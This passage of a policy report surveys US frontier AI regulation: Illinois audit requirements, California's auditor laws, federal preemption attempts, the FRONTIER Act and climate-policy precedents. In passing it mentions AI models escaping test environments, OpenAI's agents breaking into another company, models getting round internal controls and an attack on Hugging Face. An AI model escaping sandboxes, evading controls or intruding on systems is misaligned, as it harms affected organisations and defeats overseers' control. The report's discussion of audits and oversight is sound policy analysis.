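The bill originally set a deadline in 2027. Schweikert reports that amendments in May 2026 delayed it by a year, drawing on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. There is a practical case for the delay, because few organisations have audited a frontier developer and, as the trade association TechNet objected, no national standards or certifications exist for such audits.

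Because of the amendments, a developer's duty to have a safety framework under Illinois law begins on the day the audits start, 1 January 2028. An auditor who arrived that January would find almost no record of compliance to examine. This is less of a problem because California already requires large developers to publish frameworks. Large developers must register with Illinois and pay fees from January 2027, although Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the whole law.

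Wisor told legislators that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate, capabilities would double four times between the signing of the law and the start of the audit requirement.

### What an audit can establish

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed rules that the whole profession accepts, but no equivalent rules exist for frontier AI developers. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how to gather evidence and stay independent but not how much biological risk is acceptable.

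Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and to have a safety committee review the results before release. An auditor should be able to tell from the test logs and the committee's minutes whether the test took place, whether the company tested the version it released, and whether the committee met in time. Without an audit, a state has to rely on the company's word or on an employee willing to report a violation. But the auditor can't tell from these records whether the test would have exposed a dangerous model, or whether the committee set a sensible limit.

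Wisor made the same point at the signing, saying that a company could do everything in its framework and the auditor could confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants outsiders to eventually judge whether a model is ready for release. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards".

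An auditor will also struggle to find deviations from a vague framework, but an audit could still help when a promise is ambiguous. When OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by citing unclear wording in its framework, nobody outside the company had both the job of interpreting that wording and the access needed to see what OpenAI had done. An Illinois auditor would have both, and would have to explain any material deviation in a report that the company must publish.

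Audits could also be relevant to escapes from test environments. If a company's framework promises to isolate its hacking tests, the auditor can check whether it does. But a yearly audit might well come months after an escape.

TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, said the bill would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety. This objection is weak when an auditor only checks whether a test took place, but stronger when the auditor must judge whether a company has "substantially" complied or has adequate controls. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar argument made in December 2026 by Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA. He said lawmakers should first define what an audit measures, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.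 Shared standards would make audits easier to compare, but an auditor can check whether a company has kept its own specific promises without them, and waiting for them would delay those checks.

### California's auditors without an audit requirement

Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) on 9 September 2026. SB 813 deals with "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can earn or lose that title. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and independence, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence,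 transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to undergo an audit. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" that carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. That is about half right, because the panel recommended that outsiders evaluate frontier models, while the law only provides a way to recognise qualified evaluators.

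The bill was initially more ambitious and more generous to developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's successive versions, shows that the attorney general would originally have chosen private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped the presumption, along with a later plan for a new state commission. Under the final text, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence about a developer's conduct.

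The loss of the presumption benefits the public, since certification by a lenient organisation could have protected a careless company, but it also gives developers less reason to volunteer. They still have some reason to do so, because SB 53 provides no routine way to verify that a large developer follows its framework. A developer could hire one of the new organisations to check, and a good report might help it if the attorney general sued, as he later sued OpenAI.

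The two states' laws could work together. Illinois will require audits but will not vet the auditors. A company could more easily show Illinois that its auditor was competent if it chose one approved by California, which will vet auditors although it will not require audits. However, California's criteria may not appear until the day the Illinois requirement begins.

Other governments are considering similar systems. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered its officials to study independent verification. A draft bill in Congress would require audits of large frontier developers nationwide.

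### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and was not a listed supporter of SB 53 in 2025. In April 2026 its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but added that compatible laws in Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI and Anthropic later supported SB 315.

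In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted monitoring of models during tests, and better cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting round a company's internal controls. OpenAI also suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for a "national standard", Engadget reports.

On a charitable reading, OpenAI learned from its agents' recent break-in at another company, since the safeguards it requested address that failure. Binding rules would also protect OpenAI and Anthropic from less careful rivals, as Anthropic had argued when it backed SB 53. But the July attack can't explain the whole change, because Niedermeyer testified three months before it.

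The same evidence also fits a more self-interested explanation, that large developers accepted that regulation was coming and tried to keep it light and uniform. Schweikert writes that Illinois legislators were seeking a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, complained that the audits broke a principle "set out at the very beginning", that three states would follow the same framework. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, welcomed the bill but worried that such modest requirements could "get locked in as the long-term norm". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the fund that campaigned against Alex Bores over the RAISE Act.

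The audits are the best evidence against a purely cynical interpretation. They made Illinois law different from the other two states' laws and more expensive to follow, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill anyway. Kudon's warning that audits would drain startups' money is less persuasive, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue does not need one. But the audits only check whether a company keeps promises it wrote itself, and SB 315 does not restore the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models that California and New York had abandoned. The companies' support shows that they will accept outside checks on their procedures, but it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a state's decision that a model is too dangerous to release.

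### Votes across party lines

Republicans mostly voted for these laws. SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52–5, with only Republicans against, and the House 110–0 (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). California's Senate approved the final version of SB 813 37–0. These votes show that many Republicans will support a frontier bill when it reaches the floor, but because Democrats control both legislatures, they don't show whether Republicans would pass one where they hold the majority.

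Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back in the next session. Keith reports that Utah legislators are now considering whether to add mandatory audits and how to deal with companies that choose and pay their own auditors.

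Fiefia thinks the federal government should eventually handle catastrophic risk and other dangers that cross state lines, while states regulate matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Daniel Didech, the Democrat who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, also prefers a federal approach but argued that the technology was moving so fast that "states have had no choice but to step in", as quoted in IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*.

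## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Fiefia and Didech would both rather have Congress deal with catastrophic risk. The Trump administration also wanted one national policy, but it tried to stop the state laws well before proposing a replacement. From the summer of 2025, the administration and its allies in Congress tried a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, a list of recommendations to Congress and a statement from the Federal Trade Commission. By December 2026 none of these had given the federal government the power to override a state law on frontier models, but two states had backed away from AI legislation under federal pressure.

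### Who can displace a state law

Congress can override state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so by making rules, but only within the powers Congress has given it. The president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but he can use one to have federal lawyers sue a state or to direct an agency to use a power it already has.

Preemption is *express* when Congress bars states by statute from regulating a subject. Courts then decide how much the statute's wording covers. Preemption is *implied* when Congress included no such ban but a court finds that the state law can't coexist with the federal one. The usual reason is a conflict, which means that a company can't obey both laws or that the state law obstructs Congress's goals. More rarely, a court finds that federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

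The administration revoked Biden's reporting duties without replacing them. This made its own case for implied preemption harder, because a state law can't conflict with a federal law that doesn't exist.

Even without a federal statute, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against outside businesses, or that burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. They infer this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in cramped pens. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the law in effect regulates how farmers in states such as Iowa keep their pigs. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected the idea that this alone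 made the law invalid. By five votes to four, the Court also dismissed the producers' claim that the burden on trade was excessive.

The decision helps California defend SB 53, but a court could still strike the law down, because most of the justices kept the rule that courts may weigh a state law's burdens against its benefits. A developer could argue that it is worse off than a farmer because a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for the rest of the country, while nobody trains a separate frontier model for one state. But SB 53 mostly requires documents, which cost very little compared with a training run, and it treats developers inside and outside California alike.

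California lost an earlier case about pigs, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), because a federal statute barred states from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses. The state had forbidden slaughterhouses to sell meat from pigs that couldn't walk. California argued that it was regulating sales, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that the Court struck down the ban because in practice it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If Congress expressly banned state AI laws, states would find it similarly hard to avoid the ban by rewording them, which is why the administration went to Congress first.

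### Two failures in Congress

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The moratorium would have blocked laws written specifically for AI while leaving general laws, such as those against fraud, in force. Bullock says it would have replaced the AI laws with "essentially nothing". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, forced a vote on removing the moratorium. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which the moratorium would almost certainly have blocked.

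Senators probably support state regulation less than the vote suggests, since a senator who favoured a national standard could still object to ten years without any standard. Later in 2025, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill that Congress nearly always passes. That attempt also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

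### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs several parts of the government to act against state AI laws:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws in court.
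- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose certain money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme, namely funds for purposes other than building networks.
- Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce laws of this kind.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.
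- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs".

Of these measures, the FCC's standard would be the biggest threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because those laws mainly require reporting and disclosure. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications, and training a model is not obviously communication. Broadband Breakfast reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed the FCC's efforts. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the broadband money. The government can't freely attach new conditions to money that Congress has already granted, and the order withholds it only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

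The order also directs the Commerce Department to identify laws that may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing developers to disclose information. A First Amendment argument against the frontier laws may be more promising than any form of preemption. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, but a company's written judgement about how its model might cause a catastrophe is less clearly factual.

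Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has opposed each of the administration's moves since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Butler is right that the order can't eliminate state laws, because it makes no law, but it could still make them expensive to keep through lawsuits and lost grants.

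### The March framework and the FTC's theory

The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft federal legislation. They were not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or state governments' own use of AI, but the order made no such exception for frontier safety laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes it as nonbinding recommendations to Congress.

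According to AP, the framework says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers for what other people unlawfully do with their products. States could still enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection. The first restriction would cover every state frontier law, since they all regulate how companies develop models. It would also affect Republican states. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Yeshiva University, told AP that a federal law along these lines could "knock out parts of Texas's AI code". House Republican leaders endorsed the framework immediately, but any bill would also have needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

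On 1 July 2026, more than three months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a draft of its statement. The FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to try to answer accurately, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal may be violating the federal ban on deceiving consumers. A state law that requires such steering is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to the announcement (FTC, 2026).

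Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the draft as aimed at *undisclosed* objectives. A company could therefore obey both state and federal law by telling its users how the state law affects its AI's answers. EPIC (2026) objected in its comments on the draft that following a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) added that the statement would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough.

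The draft is also guidance, not a rule, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, and the FTC had not finalized it by late November. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told News From The States that its real effect is "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". Even a final version would hardly affect the frontier laws, which do not regulate how a developer's model answers questions.

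### Colorado and Utah give way

Colorado legislators passed an AI Act in 2024 to stop AI from discriminating in important decisions, such as hiring and medical care. Trump's December order named it as a law that "may even force AI models to produce false results". Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Act, as did the Justice Department. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The state had already rewritten the Act when the FTC named it as a law that might be preempted.

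Federal pressure was probably not the only cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it once while businesses lobbied for changes. The lawsuits strengthened opponents who were already succeeding.

The Colorado case is a poor guide to how a challenge to SB 53 would go. Colorado's law regulated the *use* of AI and affected many employers, lenders and hospitals. The federal government argued that preventing discrimination might require a model to give different, less accurate answers. A frontier law applies to a few large companies, and none of its duties changes a model's answers, so the government would have to rely on the First Amendment or the dormant Commerce Clause. It would also have less industry support, since Anthropic and OpenAI have backed some of these laws.

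There appears to be no suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act comparable to those against Colorado. Broadband Breakfast covered the Colorado suits in its accounts of the preemption fight at the end of November 2026 but mentioned none against the frontier laws. It could have missed a minor private case, but it would probably have mentioned a federal suit against California. A challenger may also be waiting for the RAISE Act to take effect in January 2027.

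The White House opposed a frontier AI bill directly in Utah, without going to court. Fiefia's bill, which used California's thresholds and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%. Defying the White House over AI evidently did not ruin his standing with Republican primary voters, though the result doesn't prove that they want frontier regulation.

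### The FRONTIER Act

Congress got a serious proposal of its own on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium, while Trahan had favoured more oversight. She wrote that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to hack had persuaded her to back the bill.

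In exchange for strong federal rules, the draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years after enactment. It copied some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word and would have required large developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, the federal testing centre. CAISI would have received $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget.

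Commentators disagreed about how many laws those words covered. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the words could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks courts would read the words much more broadly, because judges would probably ask what a law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did with the slaughterhouses. On that reading, the draft would also have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced some laws on children's chatbots, if companies could obey them only by changing how they train their models. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter warning that technology companies would "weaponize" the freeze in court.

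Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The table compares the two versions using summaries from Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a safety framework and an audit | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years |
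| Whose safeguards a licensed outside body must judge | The same companies | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending |
| Federal power to suspend a model | None listed | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe is imminent |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating AI development | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
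| End of the displacement | Three years after enactment | None listed |

The spending test closes most of the state laws' loophole for well-funded start-ups with little revenue. The definition of a critical safety incident is also broader. It includes loss of control and, according to the summary, doesn't require an injury, so a developer would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

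The outside body, an "independent verification organization", would do more than the auditors in Illinois. It would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to the judgement about unreasonable risk that California and New York removed from their bills, except that a private organisation would make it. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The summary doesn't cover what would happen if it found the safeguards inadequate but the danger less immediate.

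The secretary could then restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Such orders would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic none of these protections in June, when it used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 offline.

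In return, Section 9 would limit state AI laws, and Trahan's office says it is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The section bars "new substantive obligations", so a court might have to decide whether existing duties would survive. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules if they opted in. General laws would also survive, so Bonta could still have sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. Keith reports that Fiefia complained in December about a three-year limit in the bill, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia may have been referring to the June draft. The July summary implies a ban with no end date, which would be worse for the states.

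Trahan changed that part of the bargain on 19 November, when she released an outline of a rewrite based on floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but keep those more protective than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to Politico's reporting, as relayed by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

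She had not released the full text by late November, and much depends on how it defines "more protective". If the federal law kept the June draft's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York's 72-hour deadline would be stricter. That deadline would survive if courts compared the laws provision by provision, but it might not if they compared them as a whole, because New York requires no audits.

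### One national rule or fifty

The case for a single rule is partly democratic, because California legislators can decide how a company builds a model for people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out. Every other state has the same power, and the next one to use it may impose incompatible requirements. Matt Schruers of the trade association CCIA gives an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Small companies find such differences hardest to manage.

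CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

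Bullock, who opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, makes a better argument for federal rules. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security, the federal government will have to respond, and it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months. It can also write detailed rules that a state would struggle to administer. Under SB 53, xAI can comply with a framework that Bullock calls "barebones". A federal agency with the right powers could set a minimum quality for these frameworks, and it could license auditors to stop them from competing to be the least demanding.

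The states answer that they acted because Congress did not. Congress has passed no law on frontier models since the Senate rejected the moratorium, and the best bill before it borrows heavily from California law that the moratorium might have prevented. State legislatures have also moved much faster than Congress. Bullock worried mainly that the June draft would block laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more dangerous. Butler wants Congress to adopt the strongest state protections and leave any real contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption.

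The complaint about a patchwork is reasonable for AI laws in general, and CCIA's count of 131 statutes includes all kinds, but it is exaggerated for the three frontier laws, which are very similar. The federal side is clearly right about expertise, but that is a reason to pass a strong federal law, and the administration spent a year trying to remove state laws without one. Bullock would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents that replaced state rules on only those subjects. The July bill came close to that. A federal floor that states could exceed would be safer if Congress is slow to update its law, but companies would not get the uniformity they want most.

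### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. From January 2027 they will control both chambers and decide which bills reach a vote, so Congress is unlikely to pass another moratorium or the ban on regulating development that the March framework recommended. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before the old Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and Trahan will have to introduce it again. The House had only referred it to committees by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

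The Democrats' majority is too small to pass a federal floor for AI rules without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Trump, who has ruled out federal regulation of AI, could also veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. The administration also keeps its litigation task force and its influence over grants, and it can still write letters to Republican legislators.

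States may pass more AI laws before Congress passes one. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but that figure could include people angry about electricity bills as well as people worried about catastrophic risk. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Schruers expected some movement in Congress but questioned how comprehensive a law would be. Butler did not expect the president to sign one within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one in that time.

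## State climate policy under federal rollback as a precedent

American states had spent years defending climate policies against a hostile federal government before the fight over AI laws began. Two Trump administrations withdrew federal climate rules and then attacked the remaining state rules, while California and its allies sued, copied one another's laws and waited for elections. The results suggest what state AI laws might achieve without federal support. States preserved stricter car standards through Trump's first term and influenced what several manufacturers built. In his second term, Congress cancelled the most ambitious of those standards, and federal courts struck down a New York law that would have made oil companies pay for the effects of climate change.

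### California's permission to differ

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own limits on exhaust from new cars, but it left an exception for California, which had started regulating car pollution a decade before the federal government. Congress feared an "anarchic patchwork" of rules that would be a nightmare for manufacturers, according to *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The White House now makes much the same complaint about state AI laws.

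California writes a vehicle emission standard, determines that its standards as a whole protect the public at least as well as the federal ones, and asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the Clean Air Act's ban on state standards for new vehicles. The EPA may refuse only if California's determination is arbitrary, if the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards are inconsistent with the Act's requirements for federal ones. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and refused one in full only once.

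Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards if theirs are identical and they give manufacturers two years' notice. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, and can build what Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* calls "federal cars" or "California cars". By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards. The states following them accounted for 39.7% of new light-vehicle registrations, and many manufacturers found it easier to build every car to the stricter standard.

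The federal government also adopted some of California's car rules. In a June 2026 complaint against the EPA, the California Attorney General (2026) points out that federal car standards phased in from 1994 were based on ones California had adopted in 1989. California also required new cars to have on-board devices for diagnosing emissions problems two years before Congress did. This is probably the best result a state can hope for, because a rule that becomes federal law applies to drivers in states that would never have adopted it themselves.

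### How California got through Trump's first term

A 2013 waiver covered a package of standards meant to cut carbon dioxide from new cars and light trucks by 34% between the 2016 and 2025 model years. The package also required manufacturers to sell zero-emission vehicles. In September 2019 Trump's EPA withdrew the parts of the waiver covering greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles.

Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made agreements with California to keep reducing emissions. They had already invested in cleaner fleets and saw growing demand for electric cars. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the Trump administration in court. General Motors switched sides in November 2020, within weeks of Biden's election victory, and the other two followed in early 2021. All these companies wanted a single national standard, but they disagreed about whether it should be California's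 or the federal government's.

The agreements helped California hold out for about two and a half years, until Biden's EPA restored the waiver in March 2022. But they did not bind companies that refused to sign, and some signatories might have built much the same cars anyway.

### Congress revokes the waivers

The second Trump administration used the Congressional Review Act of 1996, whose effects a later EPA cannot easily undo. The act lets Congress cancel a recent federal regulation by a simple majority in each chamber, without the usual 60 votes in the Senate. Once the president signs the resolution, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

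In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three of California's waivers, including the one for the state's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. The agency had always maintained that waivers were individual decisions, like permits, and not rules that Congress could cancel under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Government Accountability Office, which is Congress's watchdog, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, both agreed with that earlier position. Senate Republicans found a procedural way round the objection, both chambers voted to cancel the waivers, and Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025.

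California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that the EPA exceeded its authority and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. Their case is difficult because the 1996 law bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge saw "a significant challenge" for some of their claims, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. The docket still listed no decision on the main claims in late October.

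The EPA tried again in June 2026, sending Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009. This time California sued before Congress voted. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell ordered the EPA to restore the waivers' original status while the case continues. She wrote that the agency had told Congress "one thing while operating differently elsewhere". Her order protects the older standards but does not bring back the three waivers Congress has already cancelled.

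Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that, at about the beginning of October, the federal government had almost no meaningful limits left on carbon pollution from cars, and California's older standards had become the most important government policy on the subject. Those standards can stop manufacturers from building dirtier cars than before, but they no longer force much improvement. Grist suggests that California might get its 2035 plan back if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. Unless a court overturns the resolutions, however, the plan would need support from Congress as well as the EPA, because the 1996 law requires Congress to authorise any substantially similar waiver.

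Even California's older vehicle-emission standards are at risk. In March 2026 the Transportation Department sued the state, claiming that its carbon dioxide and zero-emission rules regulate fuel economy, which federal law reserves for the federal government. OPB's *Trump administration sues California over the state's nation-leading vehicle-emission rules* (2026) reports that the claim also covers the less strict standards California had kept in force. Federal judges have rejected this argument before, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

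The administration has also challenged California's agreements with manufacturers. In 2023 the main truck makers promised to meet the state's standards whatever happened in court. Four of them sued in August 2025 to get out of it, and the federal government joined them. In October 2026 the government urged a judge to strike down California's attempts to enforce the stricter limits, as Chiem (2026) reported in *Feds Say Calif. 'Clean Trucks' Pact Usurps Emissions Rules*. The carmakers that helped California in 2019 have said little this time.

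### The governors who stayed with Paris

On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the US would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The governors of California, New York and Washington responded that day by founding the US Climate Alliance, whose members promise to pursue the treaty's goals in their own states. The alliance grew to about two dozen governors. Their states have roughly 55% of the country's population but produce only about 40% of its greenhouse gas emissions, because some of the biggest emitters, above all Texas, never joined.

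*Fusing subnational with national climate action is central to decarbonization* (Hultman et al., 2020) used an economic and energy model to estimate how much the commitments of American states, cities and businesses could cut national emissions. If they all kept their existing commitments, emissions would be 25% below their 2005 level by 2030. More ambitious action by the same groups would raise the cut to 37%, and adding strong federal policy would raise it to 49%.

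These are projections, and they include cities and companies as well as the alliance's states. They also count the total fall in emissions, some of which would have happened anyway as cheap gas and renewable power replaced coal, so the alliance's own contribution is much harder to estimate. Still, the gap between 37% and 49% is a reasonable indication of how much states would struggle to achieve alone, even if they did nearly everything they could.

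The alliance could not keep the US in the Paris Agreement, because only national governments and bodies such as the European Union can be parties to it. Other governments treated the US as having left when its withdrawal took effect in November 2020. The US rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Governor Newsom attended the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, to which the federal government sent no senior delegation, but he could not vote there or make commitments for the country.

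### Markets that cross borders

Some states went beyond promises and jointly put a price on carbon. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which ten northeastern states started in 2009, limits carbon dioxide from power plants by selling a fixed number of permits. *Why Have Greenhouse Emissions in RGGI States Declined?* (Murray and Maniloff, 2015) estimated that emissions in the region would have been 24% higher without the scheme. But *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that plants in neighbouring states outside the scheme produced more electricity as a result, which offset part of the reduction in emissions.

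Membership in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative has depended heavily on who governs each state. New Jersey left at the end of 2011 under a Republican governor and returned in 2020 under a Democrat. Virginia joined in 2021 and left at the end of 2023 under a Republican governor. His Democratic successor, Abigail Spanberger, won the 2025 election after promising to rejoin. Pennsylvania adopted a rule to join in 2022, spent three years in court over it, and repealed it in November 2025 under a Democratic governor to settle a state budget dispute. The initiative survived these changes because it did not depend on any single state.

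California linked its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014 so that companies in either place could use permits from the other. The first Trump administration sued the state in October 2019, arguing that it had in effect made a treaty and interfered in foreign policy. In *United States v. California* (2020), a federal district judge held that the agreement was not a treaty or a compact that needed Congress's consent, and that the government had not shown a real conflict with US foreign policy. The Biden administration dropped the appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The ruling gives states some support for practical cooperation with foreign governments, but other courts are free to disagree with it.

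### The climate order of April 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14260 on 8 April 2025. It directed the attorney general to identify state laws that burden American energy, especially laws on climate change, and to stop states from enforcing those she found illegal. Eight months later, the AI order gave the Justice Department a similar task.

On 1 May, about three weeks after the climate order, the Justice Department sued New York and Vermont over their "climate superfund" laws. These laws require the largest fossil fuel companies to help pay for adapting the state to climate change, even if they broke no rules when they produced the fuel. New York's law applied to companies responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions and would have collected $75 billion over 25 years.

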